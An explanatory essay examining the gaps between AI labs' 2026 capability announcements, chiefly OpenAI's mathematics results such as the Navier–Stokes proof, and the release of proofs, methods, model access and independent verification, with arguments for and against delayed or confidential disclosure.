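# Timing gaps between AI labs' capability announcements and verifiable technical disclosure

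## Announcement, disclosure and verification: the dates that matter

Much of what the public knows about the most advanced AI models comes from the companies that build them. A lab such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind publishes a post saying that a model has reached a certain score on a test or proved a theorem. The material outsiders need to check the claim may come out the same day or weeks later, and it may cover only part of what the lab announced. In the meantime, researchers, forecasters and regulators act on the claim, and people disagree about whether labs should make them wait for that material.

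A capability claim is a lab's public statement that a model achieved a stated result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 post that launched the company's flagship model, contains several, including one of a 98% score on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. Technical disclosure is the publication of the outputs, methods, test settings or documentation behind such a claim. A claim becomes verifiable once the lab has disclosed enough, or given enough access, for a competent outsider to confirm or refute it.

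Some claims come with an artefact, meaning something the model produced, such as a proof or a program. Anyone with the right skills can check an artefact without using the model. An outsider who wants to confirm a benchmark score, however, has to run the model again in the same harness, which is the set of tools, prompts and software around a model during a test. Changing the harness can change the score greatly. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra finished tasks 1.9 times faster than its predecessor on Mind2Web, a benchmark of chores on websites. That figure combines the effects of the new model and a faster harness, and a reader cannot tell how much each contributed.

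When labs release a model, they usually publish a system card (some call it a model card), which reports the model's capabilities, safety tests and limits. The developer writes the card, so it counts as disclosure and not as an outside check. An independent test is one that a body other than the developer runs and reports. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs one on unsolved mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets a Python tool, a command line, web search and four attempts at each problem, with a budget of one million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes) per attempt. A mathematician has to confirm a solution before Epoch adds it to the headline chart.

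### Six dates and the lags between them

Six events matter to anyone who wants to check a claim, and each has its own date:

1. The lab obtains the result.
2. The lab announces the claim.
3. The lab publishes the artefact, if there is one.
4. The lab documents its methods and test settings, including the prompts, the computing budget, the number of attempts and any human help.
5. The lab makes the model available to outsiders.
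6. An outside body tests the result.

A disclosure lag is the number of days from the claim to one of the other events. The figure means little unless the event is specified, because a lab can publish its proofs soon after the claim but take much longer to release its model.

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI released the manuscripts, computer-checkable versions of the proofs and the model's narration of its own thinking with the announcement. The model was an internal version of Astra, which was then unreleased. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机* from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. The lag was therefore zero days for the supporting material and 33 days for public access to the model,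 assuming that the released model closely resembled the internal one.

The lag can also be negative, with outside verification coming before the announcement. In mid-May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem about how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane. OpenAI wrote that a group of external mathematicians had already checked the proof and written a companion paper explaining it. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) adds that the company had given several mathematicians early access and published their reactions.

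Safety documents can also be published before a model is released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, announced that the model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. Customers got the model two days later.

If the later event has not happened yet, the lag can only be given as a minimum, as of a stated date.

Technical disclosure and public access can come at different times, as two older OpenAI models show. In May 2020, Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a paper of some 75 pages. They gave the model's size (175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training), its architecture and its mix of training texts, and spent a section on a filtering bug that had left some test questions in the training data. Outsiders could not apply for access until June. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023,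 it published exam scores and a system card, and paying ChatGPT users could try the model the same day. But in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety.

### What an outsider may want to verify

Suppose a lab announces that its model has proved a theorem. Some outsiders might want to know whether the proof is correct. Others might care more about provenance, or whether the model produced the proof in the way the lab described. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the model, or to worry about it, will ask about reliability, meaning whether it can do such things regularly or did this only once.

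In mathematics, correctness has become the easiest of these to establish. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write proofs in steps small enough for a computer to check. A compact program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company's commentary on the August release, explains that an accepted proof is guaranteed to prove the statement as written in Lean. A person still has to check that this statement matches the conjecture in the title. The commentary also covers ways a Lean file could pass without a complete proof, including the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept an unproved step, and an extra axiom that assumes what should have been proved. The ten main files in the August release contain neither. Anyone can repeat the check on their own computer, without access to the model or permission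 from OpenAI.

Lean would accept the same proof from a doctoral student, a public chatbot or many copies of an unreleased model, so its acceptance doesn't show who or what produced the proof. To check that, an outsider would need the prompts, the logs, and an account of what material the model had been trained on or given and what the staff did during the work.

Staff can do a good deal to guide AI agents towards a result. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found its best-known proof. It ran groups of AI agents, which were copies of the model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another. Staff gave the groups different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof. When one group solved a related but easier problem, staff moved agents from other work and prompted them with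 that solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and share them with other groups, and the group that succeeded had received such guidance. The account is detailed and plausible, but outsiders have only the company's word for it. OpenAI also wrote that it could not rule out that de-identified data from two outside researchers' use of its products had helped improve its models, which bears on the priority dispute that Axios covered in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

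Reliability is harder still, because a published success gives no information about the failures. Epoch AI calls recent AI results in mathematics "an existence proof" because they establish that AI can make major contributions to research but leave several other questions open. To judge reliability, an outsider needs to know how many problems were attempted. A model that solved ten of twelve problems would be far more reliable than one that solved ten of ten thousand. After the August release, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had paid to attempt without reaching a solution (Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*).

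Reliability also depends on the harness and the token budget. Epoch allows a model at most four million output tokens per problem across four attempts. OpenAI used about 130 billion on the Navier–Stokes problem, more than 30,000 times as many. A model could fail Epoch's test and still solve the same problem with OpenAI's resources, so a statement about reliability is useful only if it specifies the harness and the budget. Outsiders can measure reliability themselves only when they can run the model repeatedly under conditions they control.

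### OpenAI's mathematics model of 2026

The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof is a good example because OpenAI made two large claims about it within a fortnight and handled them differently. OpenAI began training it on 28 August 2026 and describes it in its posts as an internal model, "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra.

| Event | Navier–Stokes proof | More than 100 open problems |
|---|---|---|
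| Result obtained | 5 September | Between 28 August and 21 September |
| Claim announced | 8 September | 21 September |
| Artefact published | 8 September (0 days after the claim) | 6 October (15 days) |
| Methods and settings documented | 8 September, in outline (0 days) | 6 October, in part (15 days) |
| Model made available | No confirmed date | No confirmed date |
| Result independently tested | Lean proof open to outside checks from 8 September; no known outside test of the model | Manuscripts open to outside checks from 6 October; no known outside test of the model |

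The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems, including whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI started work on the problem on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had resolved two of the prize problems. About 88 hours later, a group of on the order of 10,000 agents running at once had produced a proof that the breakdown can happen. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it, finishing on 6 September. OpenAI announced the result on 8 September and published the written proof and the Lean version the same day, so anyone could verify the proof from then on.

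OpenAI gave much less detail with the second claim, which it made at the start of a post about an advisory group. In the post, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company wrote that the model had by then solved more than 100 long-standing open problems in most branches of mathematics. The group, AGMAI, has nine members, all researchers, including the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. It formed after OpenAI approached some of them, and it is independent of the company and unpaid. Its first task was to advise on how OpenAI should release the results. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, AGMAI wrote that OpenAI had announced many results "without giving details". The group also asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on private models.

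For 15 days, mathematicians had a number but no proofs. Press reports added to the expectation, including Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem*, which The Information published later in September. The eventual release did include work on another prize problem, the Hodge conjecture, but only a proof for one special class of objects, the CM abelian varieties.

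OpenAI published the results on 6 October in a public GitHub repository. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 78 were counterexamples. The release was far larger than the "more than 100" results claimed in September, so the 15-day lag applies only to those OpenAI already had on 21 September. OpenAI announced any results the model found after that date at the same time as it released their manuscripts.

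Outsiders could verify quite a lot about the results' correctness. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. The rest needed mathematicians to read them. Constantin reported that OpenAI warned some of these could have issues, and promised to fix any issues while keeping every earlier version public.

The company disclosed much less about how the proofs were produced. It told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, a far simpler set-up than the one for Navier–Stokes, but it published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. It identified two exceptions to its standard procedure: the Hodge result and a theorem about the Riemann zeta function whose write-up a person had edited for readability.

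OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gave information about reliability that the company had not provided in August. It reported the number of problems tried, about 4,000, and the average compute used per result, roughly three hours of thinking time on ChatGPT Pro. Outsiders could now calculate a success rate, though only from OpenAI's own count and choice of problems.

Three weeks later, on 26 October, OpenAI tried another arrangement. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three further results in mathematics, computer science and physics. It described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to work through them, which made outside review part of the release plan from the start.

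The date of public access is the hardest to fill in. On 6 October OpenAI wrote that it was "working to responsibly release the model". It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Willison 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*), and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents that model as a tool for demanding professional work. It is uncertain whether GPT-6.2 Astra is the mathematics model under a product name. If it is, public access came 70 days after the Navier–Stokes claim; otherwise, the mathematics model was still not public on 5 December, 88 days after the claim.

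Even if OpenAI releases the model that solved Navier–Stokes, testing it will be difficult because the public version will probably differ from the versions that found the proof. OpenAI was still training the model during the effort, and staff switched the agents to a newer version as soon as one was ready. The model had improved further by the time OpenAI announced the proof on 8 September.

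## The case for publishing the evidence together with the claim

Mathematicians were objecting to results announced by press release months before OpenAI claimed, in September 2026, to have solved more than 100 open problems. In June, Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) complained in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* that AI results often reach the public through blog posts and press releases, without a paper or anything else experts would need to evaluate them. They wrote that publicity then runs "on market timelines", ahead of the process by which mathematicians judge one another's work. The International Mathematical Union, the field's worldwide body, has endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

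Many who share this complaint want labs to publish the evidence at the same time as the claim. Their combined argument is roughly that people act on a claim as soon as they hear it, whether they are investing, making policy or planning research. They can't tell how much to discount it unless they know how the lab got the result. If the evidence comes later, the lab decides what to reveal after the claim has already had its effect. On this argument, the lab should wait until it can publish both.

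### What a claim does before anyone checks it

Claims spread quickly. OpenAI's post on X about its October release had 15.2 million views by the next day, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reproduced it in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026). Few of those viewers can have read any of the 722 manuscripts.

The best evidence that an unsupported claim can redirect research is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, which a rumour set off. *A Modest Proposal* (2026), by Peter Woit of Columbia University's mathematics department, cites an estimate that OpenAI then devoted more than $10 million of resources to the problem. The researchers Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on Navier–Stokes for a year with some help from AI agents. A commenter on Woit's post who met them that week said neither slept on the Sunday before OpenAI's announcement because they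 were rushing to release their own papers. Another commenter expected mathematicians to become as secretive as Andrew Wiles, who worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for years without telling most colleagues.

Still, OpenAI's effort ended in a correct proof, so acting on an unverified claim isn't always a waste.

The argument about money and policy relies more on incentives than on examples. Alper and colleagues warn governments that technology companies have a strong commercial reason to overstate what their products can do. They advise policymakers to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases or popular reporting. They don't give an example of an announcement that moved a market or changed a law.

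### Why outsiders need the method

The problem of discounting a claim arose when AI labs announced that their models had done well on questions from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation "cannot validate the methods". Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* reported that he had doubts about how much computing power the labs had used, whether humans had been involved and whether anyone could reproduce the results. The mathematician Terence Tao made the related point that what AI can do depends on how the tester sets up the test.

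Marcus applied the same reasoning to OpenAI's October release. He objected to a passage that referred to the "same procedure" and "an unreleased model" without explaining either, and wrote that it "would never pass peer review". He listed what he thought was missing:

- **Procedure:** whether the model wrote each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or whether it went back and forth between drafts and checks.
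- **Architecture:** how OpenAI had built the system.
- **Failure rate:** how often the model had tried and failed.
- **Training:** what data OpenAI had used, including any artificial data, and what further training it had done.

Marcus argued that without these, nobody could tell whether the system was a step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean and artificial data that would work only where a computer can check the answers.

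Marcus was too harsh in saying that outsiders knew "nothing about the failure rate", because OpenAI had given the number of problems attempted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported it as roughly 4,000. If each of the 372 groups of results answers one of those problems, about 9% of the problems led to something OpenAI published, and about 6% to a full solution. These figures would be more informative if outsiders knew how hard the other problems were.

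Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI had also disclosed its single-prompt procedure. This makes heavy human guidance less likely, but it doesn't answer Marcus's question about iteration, because one prompt can start hours of trial and error.

Marcus's complaint about training holds up better, and it matters most when judging what the proofs show about the model. Alper and colleagues explain that mathematics attracts AI developers because a computer can check a formal proof without human help, so a lab can generate endless problems and use the checks as feedback for training. Labs often assume that skills learned this way will carry over to general reasoning. Outsiders can't test that assumption from the proofs alone, however many there are. They would need to know how OpenAI trained the model, or be able to try the model on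 work that a computer can't check.

### Who decides what comes out later

A lab that publishes its claim first can choose which parts of the record to release, as OpenAI did when it shared the prompts for only ten of its October proofs. A commenter on Woit's post wrote that OpenAI had refused to share prompts before, and suspected that it wanted to hide any human guidance and give its model all the credit. The motive is speculation, but outsiders can't rule it out without the full records.

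The lab also controls the timing. On 27 October, the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a request from AGMAI for immediate release, apparently of the results OpenAI had announced the day before. OpenAI had said it was waiting for a Lean version of the work, which by its own account was now finished. AGMAI therefore saw "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further". It also wanted equal access for everyone, although it expressed respect for the scientists OpenAI had asked to lead the work.

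Outsiders have little power to make labs publish evidence with their claims. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) wrote that labs are free to ignore the group and will probably try to spin its recommendations. He joined anyway, partly because he thought the labs' recent releases had been "undermining the usual standards of scientific practice" and that mathematicians could hardly complain if they refused to say how to do better.

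People who run tests have more leverage, because a lab that wants an independent score has to accept their terms. First Proof, which measures how well AI models can contribute to research-level mathematics, will require access and transparency from any company in its second round, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. But a lab can avoid such conditions by choosing its own problems and announcing the results on its own website.

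Later disclosure can be better. When OpenAI released proofs immediately in August, it left out the number of problems it had tried, but it included that number in October, after the 15-day wait. The delay gave mathematicians time to ask for a better release. AGMAI published its advice during the wait, and OpenAI wrote that it had drawn on that advice.

### Woit's proposal and the objections to it

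Woit published his proposal on 9 September, the day after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof. Most discussion had been about whether the proof was correct or understandable. Woit wanted people to ask "exactly how was this done?" He proposed that mathematicians adopt a version of the ethical standards of experimental science, which require experimenters to describe their set-up as well as their results. Anyone who gets a proof from AI agents would have to explain in detail how they used them. In the Navier–Stokes case, that meant disclosing the agents, the training data, the prompts and the dates.

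He gave three reasons. Other mathematicians could adopt the methods and improve on them. The dates and training data would help settle who deserved priority. Journals could decide how to treat a result that someone got by typing "solve problem X", as opposed to one that took human insight.

Woit first complained that these announcements came with no information about method. After a reader pointed him to OpenAI's write-up, he added an update with OpenAI's account of the rumour. Another reader noted that OpenAI had also described the workflow and the number of tokens. So the complaint was overstated, but OpenAI still hadn't supplied most of what Woit wanted.

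Alper and colleagues had asked for something similar but more modest. In their declaration, they recommend that mathematicians add a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section to their papers, and that collaborations with industry meet at least the same standards. One reason is that papers written with AI's help are harder to review, and it helps reviewers to know which tools the author used. Another is that they treat it as a basic value of mathematics that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand an argument. They also note that research which depends on AI puts people without access to it at a disadvantage. They advise mathematicians choosing tools that protecting such values may be worth a delay in getting results.

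Several readers of Woit's post thought he was asking for too much. Andrew argued that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematical research, and that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration repeatable. Michael Bussmann similarly objected to demanding more of a language model than of a person, who could publish a complete, rigorous proof, say the idea came in the shower, and still meet every standard of the profession. George predicted that OpenAI would defend itself the same way, by saying it had nothing to explain once Lean had verified the proof.

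The objection works for the theorem, because mathematicians can use the Navier–Stokes result without knowing how OpenAI found it. But OpenAI also claimed that its model found the proof, and that is a claim about an experiment on software. A Lean certificate is no evidence for that claim. For the capability claim, experimental science is a better comparison than ordinary mathematics.

The comparison with human authors is also less favourable to the labs than Andrew and Bussmann suggest. AGMAI points out that mathematicians expect authors to understand, verify and take responsibility for their own arguments. Mathematicians who make major advances usually also give talks about their work and answer colleagues' questions. Nobody can do this when a model produces a proof that nobody yet understands. A record of how the agents worked would partly make up for this.

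A lab can often provide such a record when a person couldn't. Peter Shor, another commenter, described a case in which a mathematician mentioned a problem and an approach to a researcher at another university, who soon posted a paper with a similar result. The first mathematician could do little to show what had been said, because a conversation leaves no log. A company can store the prompts and messages its AI agents work through, with dates.

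Reproduction is a harder problem for the proposal. A reader called Francesco noted that outsiders could repeat the work only with the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes these for its leading models. Another reader, TS, added that OpenAI had kept changing the model and its training data during the work. Even with the weights, few people could afford a run of this size. Bussmann compared it to the Large Hadron Collider, which other physicists can't rebuild either. Physicists still publish detailed descriptions of their detectors, though he noted that these often appear in separate technical papers.

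Woit replied to Andrew, "This isn't about reproducibility." He wanted mathematicians, individually and as a community, to understand what these tools were doing and decide how to deal with them. He had already written in the post that reproducibility was less of a concern in mathematics, where people can check the proof itself.

OpenAI's disclosures illustrate how compute figures can help mathematicians even when they can't repeat the work. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 billion tokens, while the average October result took only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. These figures give mathematicians a rough idea of which problems one agent can handle and which may need a huge, expensive search. Without the figures, the two sets of proofs would look like evidence of the same ability.

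But Woit's answer doesn't make the capability claim verifiable, because outsiders without access to the model still have to trust the lab's description of its methods. His reasons also don't require same-day publication. If OpenAI released the records a month later, mathematicians could still learn from the prompts and probably settle most questions of priority. The case for publishing the records with the claim therefore depends on what people do in the meantime, and the evidence on that is stronger for research than for money and policy.

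### Private testing and unequal access

Publishing everything on the same day would still not satisfy some mathematicians. A week after the Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medal winners issued a statement about a "severe misalignment" between their field and the technology industry, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). Hairer wrote that nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed it by 22 September. OpenAI's response to the statement led to the creation of AGMAI.

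AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and got more than 600 replies. Its recommendations include publishing the prompts and computing costs, but it first asks labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use, a practice it does "not endorse." If labs agreed, much of the timing problem would disappear, because outsiders could try the model as soon as they heard the claim.

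The group's other concern is fairness. In *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, Alonso (2026) reports that AGMAI calls for equal access to the technology so that science doesn't split into a hierarchy. Otherwise, people inside the labs could attack open problems with the strongest models while everyone else worked with weaker ones. The mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026) summarised the advice more bluntly, saying that labs would help mathematics more if they simply gave all mathematicians equal access to their best models.

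OpenAI replied to the request in its October post without mentioning it directly. The company said it wanted to give scientists access to its most advanced capabilities and was working to release the model responsibly. It said it therefore needed to keep testing its unreleased models on scientific problems, including mathematical ones, and that this testing would speed up its work on tools for researchers.

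The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which campaigns for a science centred on human understanding, objected to the October release in its *Statements* (2026). It accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring that group's central request. It wrote that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that releasing more than 700 files at once was "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

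After a mathematician at Anthropic announced an AI-generated Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, AHM (2026) wrote that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that AI companies had too much power over research and needed democratic oversight. It also argued that no mathematician could be fully certain that the proof was correct. The computer check answers that last objection, but neither it nor faster disclosure would answer the others.

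Not all mathematicians want to cut ties. Thirty-two people from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships between the three sectors, guided by mathematicians.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for internal testing. GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath left a stronger model almost no room to improve, and unsolved problems are one of the few ways left to measure such a model. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI had to announce the results on 21 September. It could have tested the model privately, prepared the manuscripts and published them with the announcement on 6 October. Everyone else would then have learned about the model's progress 15 days later, but with the evidence.

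## The case for announcing first, and for disclosing later or in confidence

People who defend these gaps think that waiting for the evidence before announcing has drawbacks too. They make four arguments: early notice lets society prepare, some details would help attackers, rivals could copy published methods, and an auditor or government can check a claim in confidence. Each argument justifies withholding only particular material, and only for a particular time.

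### Early notice

OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof while it was still training the model. One reason it gave was to "inform the world about the pace of AI progress". A lab may use a powerful model internally for months before it can release or fully document it. If the lab says nothing in that time, only its staff can plan for what is coming.

Mathematicians reacted quickly. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) celebrated the result but called the public's lack of access to the model "a major problem". The Fields medallists' declaration followed the next day. If OpenAI had waited until it could release the model, this discussion would have started much later. But OpenAI published the proof with the claim, so mathematicians could check the result they were reacting to.

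There is also a case for releasing results before anyone can explain them well. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what an AI system produces. He pointed out that some human proofs also run to thousands of pages and take decades. If he is right, withholding a correct proof until the lab can explain it would only delay the people best able to help.

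This argument justifies a gap of perhaps a few weeks between the claim and the finished documents, as long as the lab gives a date for them. The claim also has to be specific enough for people to act on. OpenAI's September claim about more than 100 problems was too vague, because a doctoral student working on an open problem couldn't tell whether it was one of them. OpenAI could have published a list of the problems that day.

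Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is a better example, because many people could act on it. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages with the announcement but did not make the model generally available. It gave access through Project Glasswing to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to dozens of other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before models with similar abilities became common. Everyone else who runs software learned that they should expect many urgent updates.

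### Details that would help attackers

Anthropic also withheld most of what Mythos Preview had found. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026) reports that more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. It describes some that had been patched, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. For some of the others, Anthropic published hash commitments and promised to release the details within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the people who could fix it.

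This gap is very well justified. Publishing a working attack on unpatched software would put its users at risk, and the reason for secrecy ends once they have had time to install a fix. Security researchers followed similar rules long before AI models could do this work. In the meantime, though, outsiders couldn't confirm the overall number of flaws, and Anthropic chose which examples they saw. The risk to users also doesn't justify withholding the number of runs, the computing cost or the amount of human help, since none of these would be much use to an attacker.

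It is harder to say how long a lab may withhold the model itself on these grounds, because no single patch makes a model safe to release. OpenAI faced this problem in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, it announced that it would not release the full model for fear that people would use it to write fake news, spam and abuse. Instead, it published a research paper, a much smaller version of the model and samples of GPT-2's writing. OpenAI noted that the best-known sample, a news story about unicorns in the Andes, had taken ten tries.

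OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. Meanwhile, it worked with outside researchers who studied how convincing people found the text and how extremists might use the model. By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

Critics objected from the start. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and making the results harder to reproduce. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University mocked the alarmed press coverage in a post titled *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. Hugh Zhang argued in *Dear OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that releasing the model would protect people. He thought Photoshop had done little harm because everyone knew photographs could be faked.

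In August 2019 two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full GPT-2 model, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 to train. After that, OpenAI's refusal to release the original could do little to stop a determined attacker. It's hard to know whether the delay prevented any harm, because the lack of visible misuse fits both OpenAI's view that caution was worthwhile and the critics' view that the danger was exaggerated. But the episode suggests that withholding a model protects people only until someone else releases one as good, so a lab should review the decision whenever a rival catches up.

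### Trade secrets

Labs spend heavily on research, and a rival that could read the full method on the day of the announcement would get much of the benefit without paying for it. If labs had to publish their methods with every claim, they might stop making claims about unreleased models, and the public would then know less than it does now. Wider copying could also help developers who take fewer precautions.

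The competitive argument is strongest for architecture and training methods, which OpenAI withheld for GPT-4. It can also apply to a model's written reasoning, because rivals can train their own models on that text. When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users and cited competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

A lab could reasonably keep secrets like these for years, but few of the facts needed to interpret a result are as valuable. OpenAI revealed that its agents had sent 4.9 million messages and written about 300 billion tokens across all the problems in its September effort. A rival learns little from the number of failed attempts or the amount of human help.

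Competition is a doubtful reason for withholding prompts. Axios' *AI is changing math* reported that Anthropic employees working on the Riemann hypothesis told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it and, after a failed run, to "believe in yourself". It's hard to see what a competitor would gain from that. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reported that OpenAI offered to share its Navier–Stokes prompts with an Anthropic employee, so OpenAI could hardly refuse to publish them on the grounds that its main rival might see them.

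A lab that keeps its training secret should also claim less, and stick to what people can check from the proofs.

### Checking in confidence

Confidential auditing is a way to test claims that depend on secrets. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, has argued for it with colleagues since at least 2020. Their *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) starts from the problem that labs make promises outsiders can't verify. An independent auditor with enough information and a reputation to protect could verify some of them.

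Brundage and colleagues developed the idea in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues that public transparency isn't enough, partly because some details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and partly because interpreting them takes expertise. They note that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts and food supply chains. They propose giving auditors deep, secure access to non-public information so that they can verify a company's claims and compare its practices with a standard. They define four levels of assurance so that readers can tell a brief inspection from a thorough one. The lowest involves audits of limited duration, while at the highest, auditors would monitor the company continuously, using methods meant to work even if it tried to deceive them.

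*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, explains that an auditor who can only send a model questions and read its answers may miss problems that would show up in its internal workings. Access to the weights allows stronger tests, and the training data and internal documents help the auditor understand how the developer got its results. The paper suggests limiting leaks with technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as having auditors work on the developer's premises.

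If a confidential audit works, the underlying details can stay private indefinitely. The auditor would still have to publish at least what it checked, what access it had, who paid and whether the claim held up, because a secret report gives the public no reason to trust the claim. The auditor could publish this on the day of the announcement if the lab brought it in early enough. Some laws already require labs to send governments confidential reports, but these aren't audits, because the labs write them about themselves.

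Even a good audit would leave some critics unsatisfied. It could confirm that a model produced a proof from a single prompt, for example, but mathematicians wouldn't learn from it how to get similar results. The public would also have to trust an auditor that may depend on the industry for its income.

### The Navier–Stokes priority dispute

Many critics suspect that labs use the gap between announcement and disclosure mainly to compete with one another, whatever other reasons they give. The best-documented example is the Navier–Stokes dispute, although not all of the documents support the suspicion.

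Both sides in the dispute built on the public work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. But their method relied on a mathematically messy outside force, and the prize problem allows only a smooth one.

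Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic set out to remove this obstacle, using several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. On 15 August they got a proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and a week later they had verified it in Lean. They didn't announce it, because Buckmaster found the AI-written proof horrendous to read and wanted mathematicians to see a proper paper first.

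Rumours got out anyway. The writer Andrew Curran posted a "prediction" on X that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes and that the proof was out for expert review. Every detail was wrong, but the post reached 3.4 million views, according to *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), eChai Ventures' collection of posts from the dispute. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, tried to trace the rumour and found that none of the people spreading it at OpenAI could name a source outside the company.

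OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that the company had heard Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem and was "curious if ours could do it too". Nearly 100 agents first settled the version of the Euler question with no outside force, in about 50 hours. About 10,000 agents then found the Navier–Stokes proof. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, put the computing cost at several million dollars, less than the estimate of over $10 million that Woit cited.

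Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September. He said that the rumour was probably about him, that his work with Alpöge was a personal collaboration and that they would publish soon. The mathematician asked for details so that they could "avoid competing", and offered computing power. Buckmaster suggested talking the following week. On Sunday 6 September, after finishing its proof, OpenAI asked to speak to him that day. Bubeck joined two calls with him that afternoon, and Alpöge was on neither.

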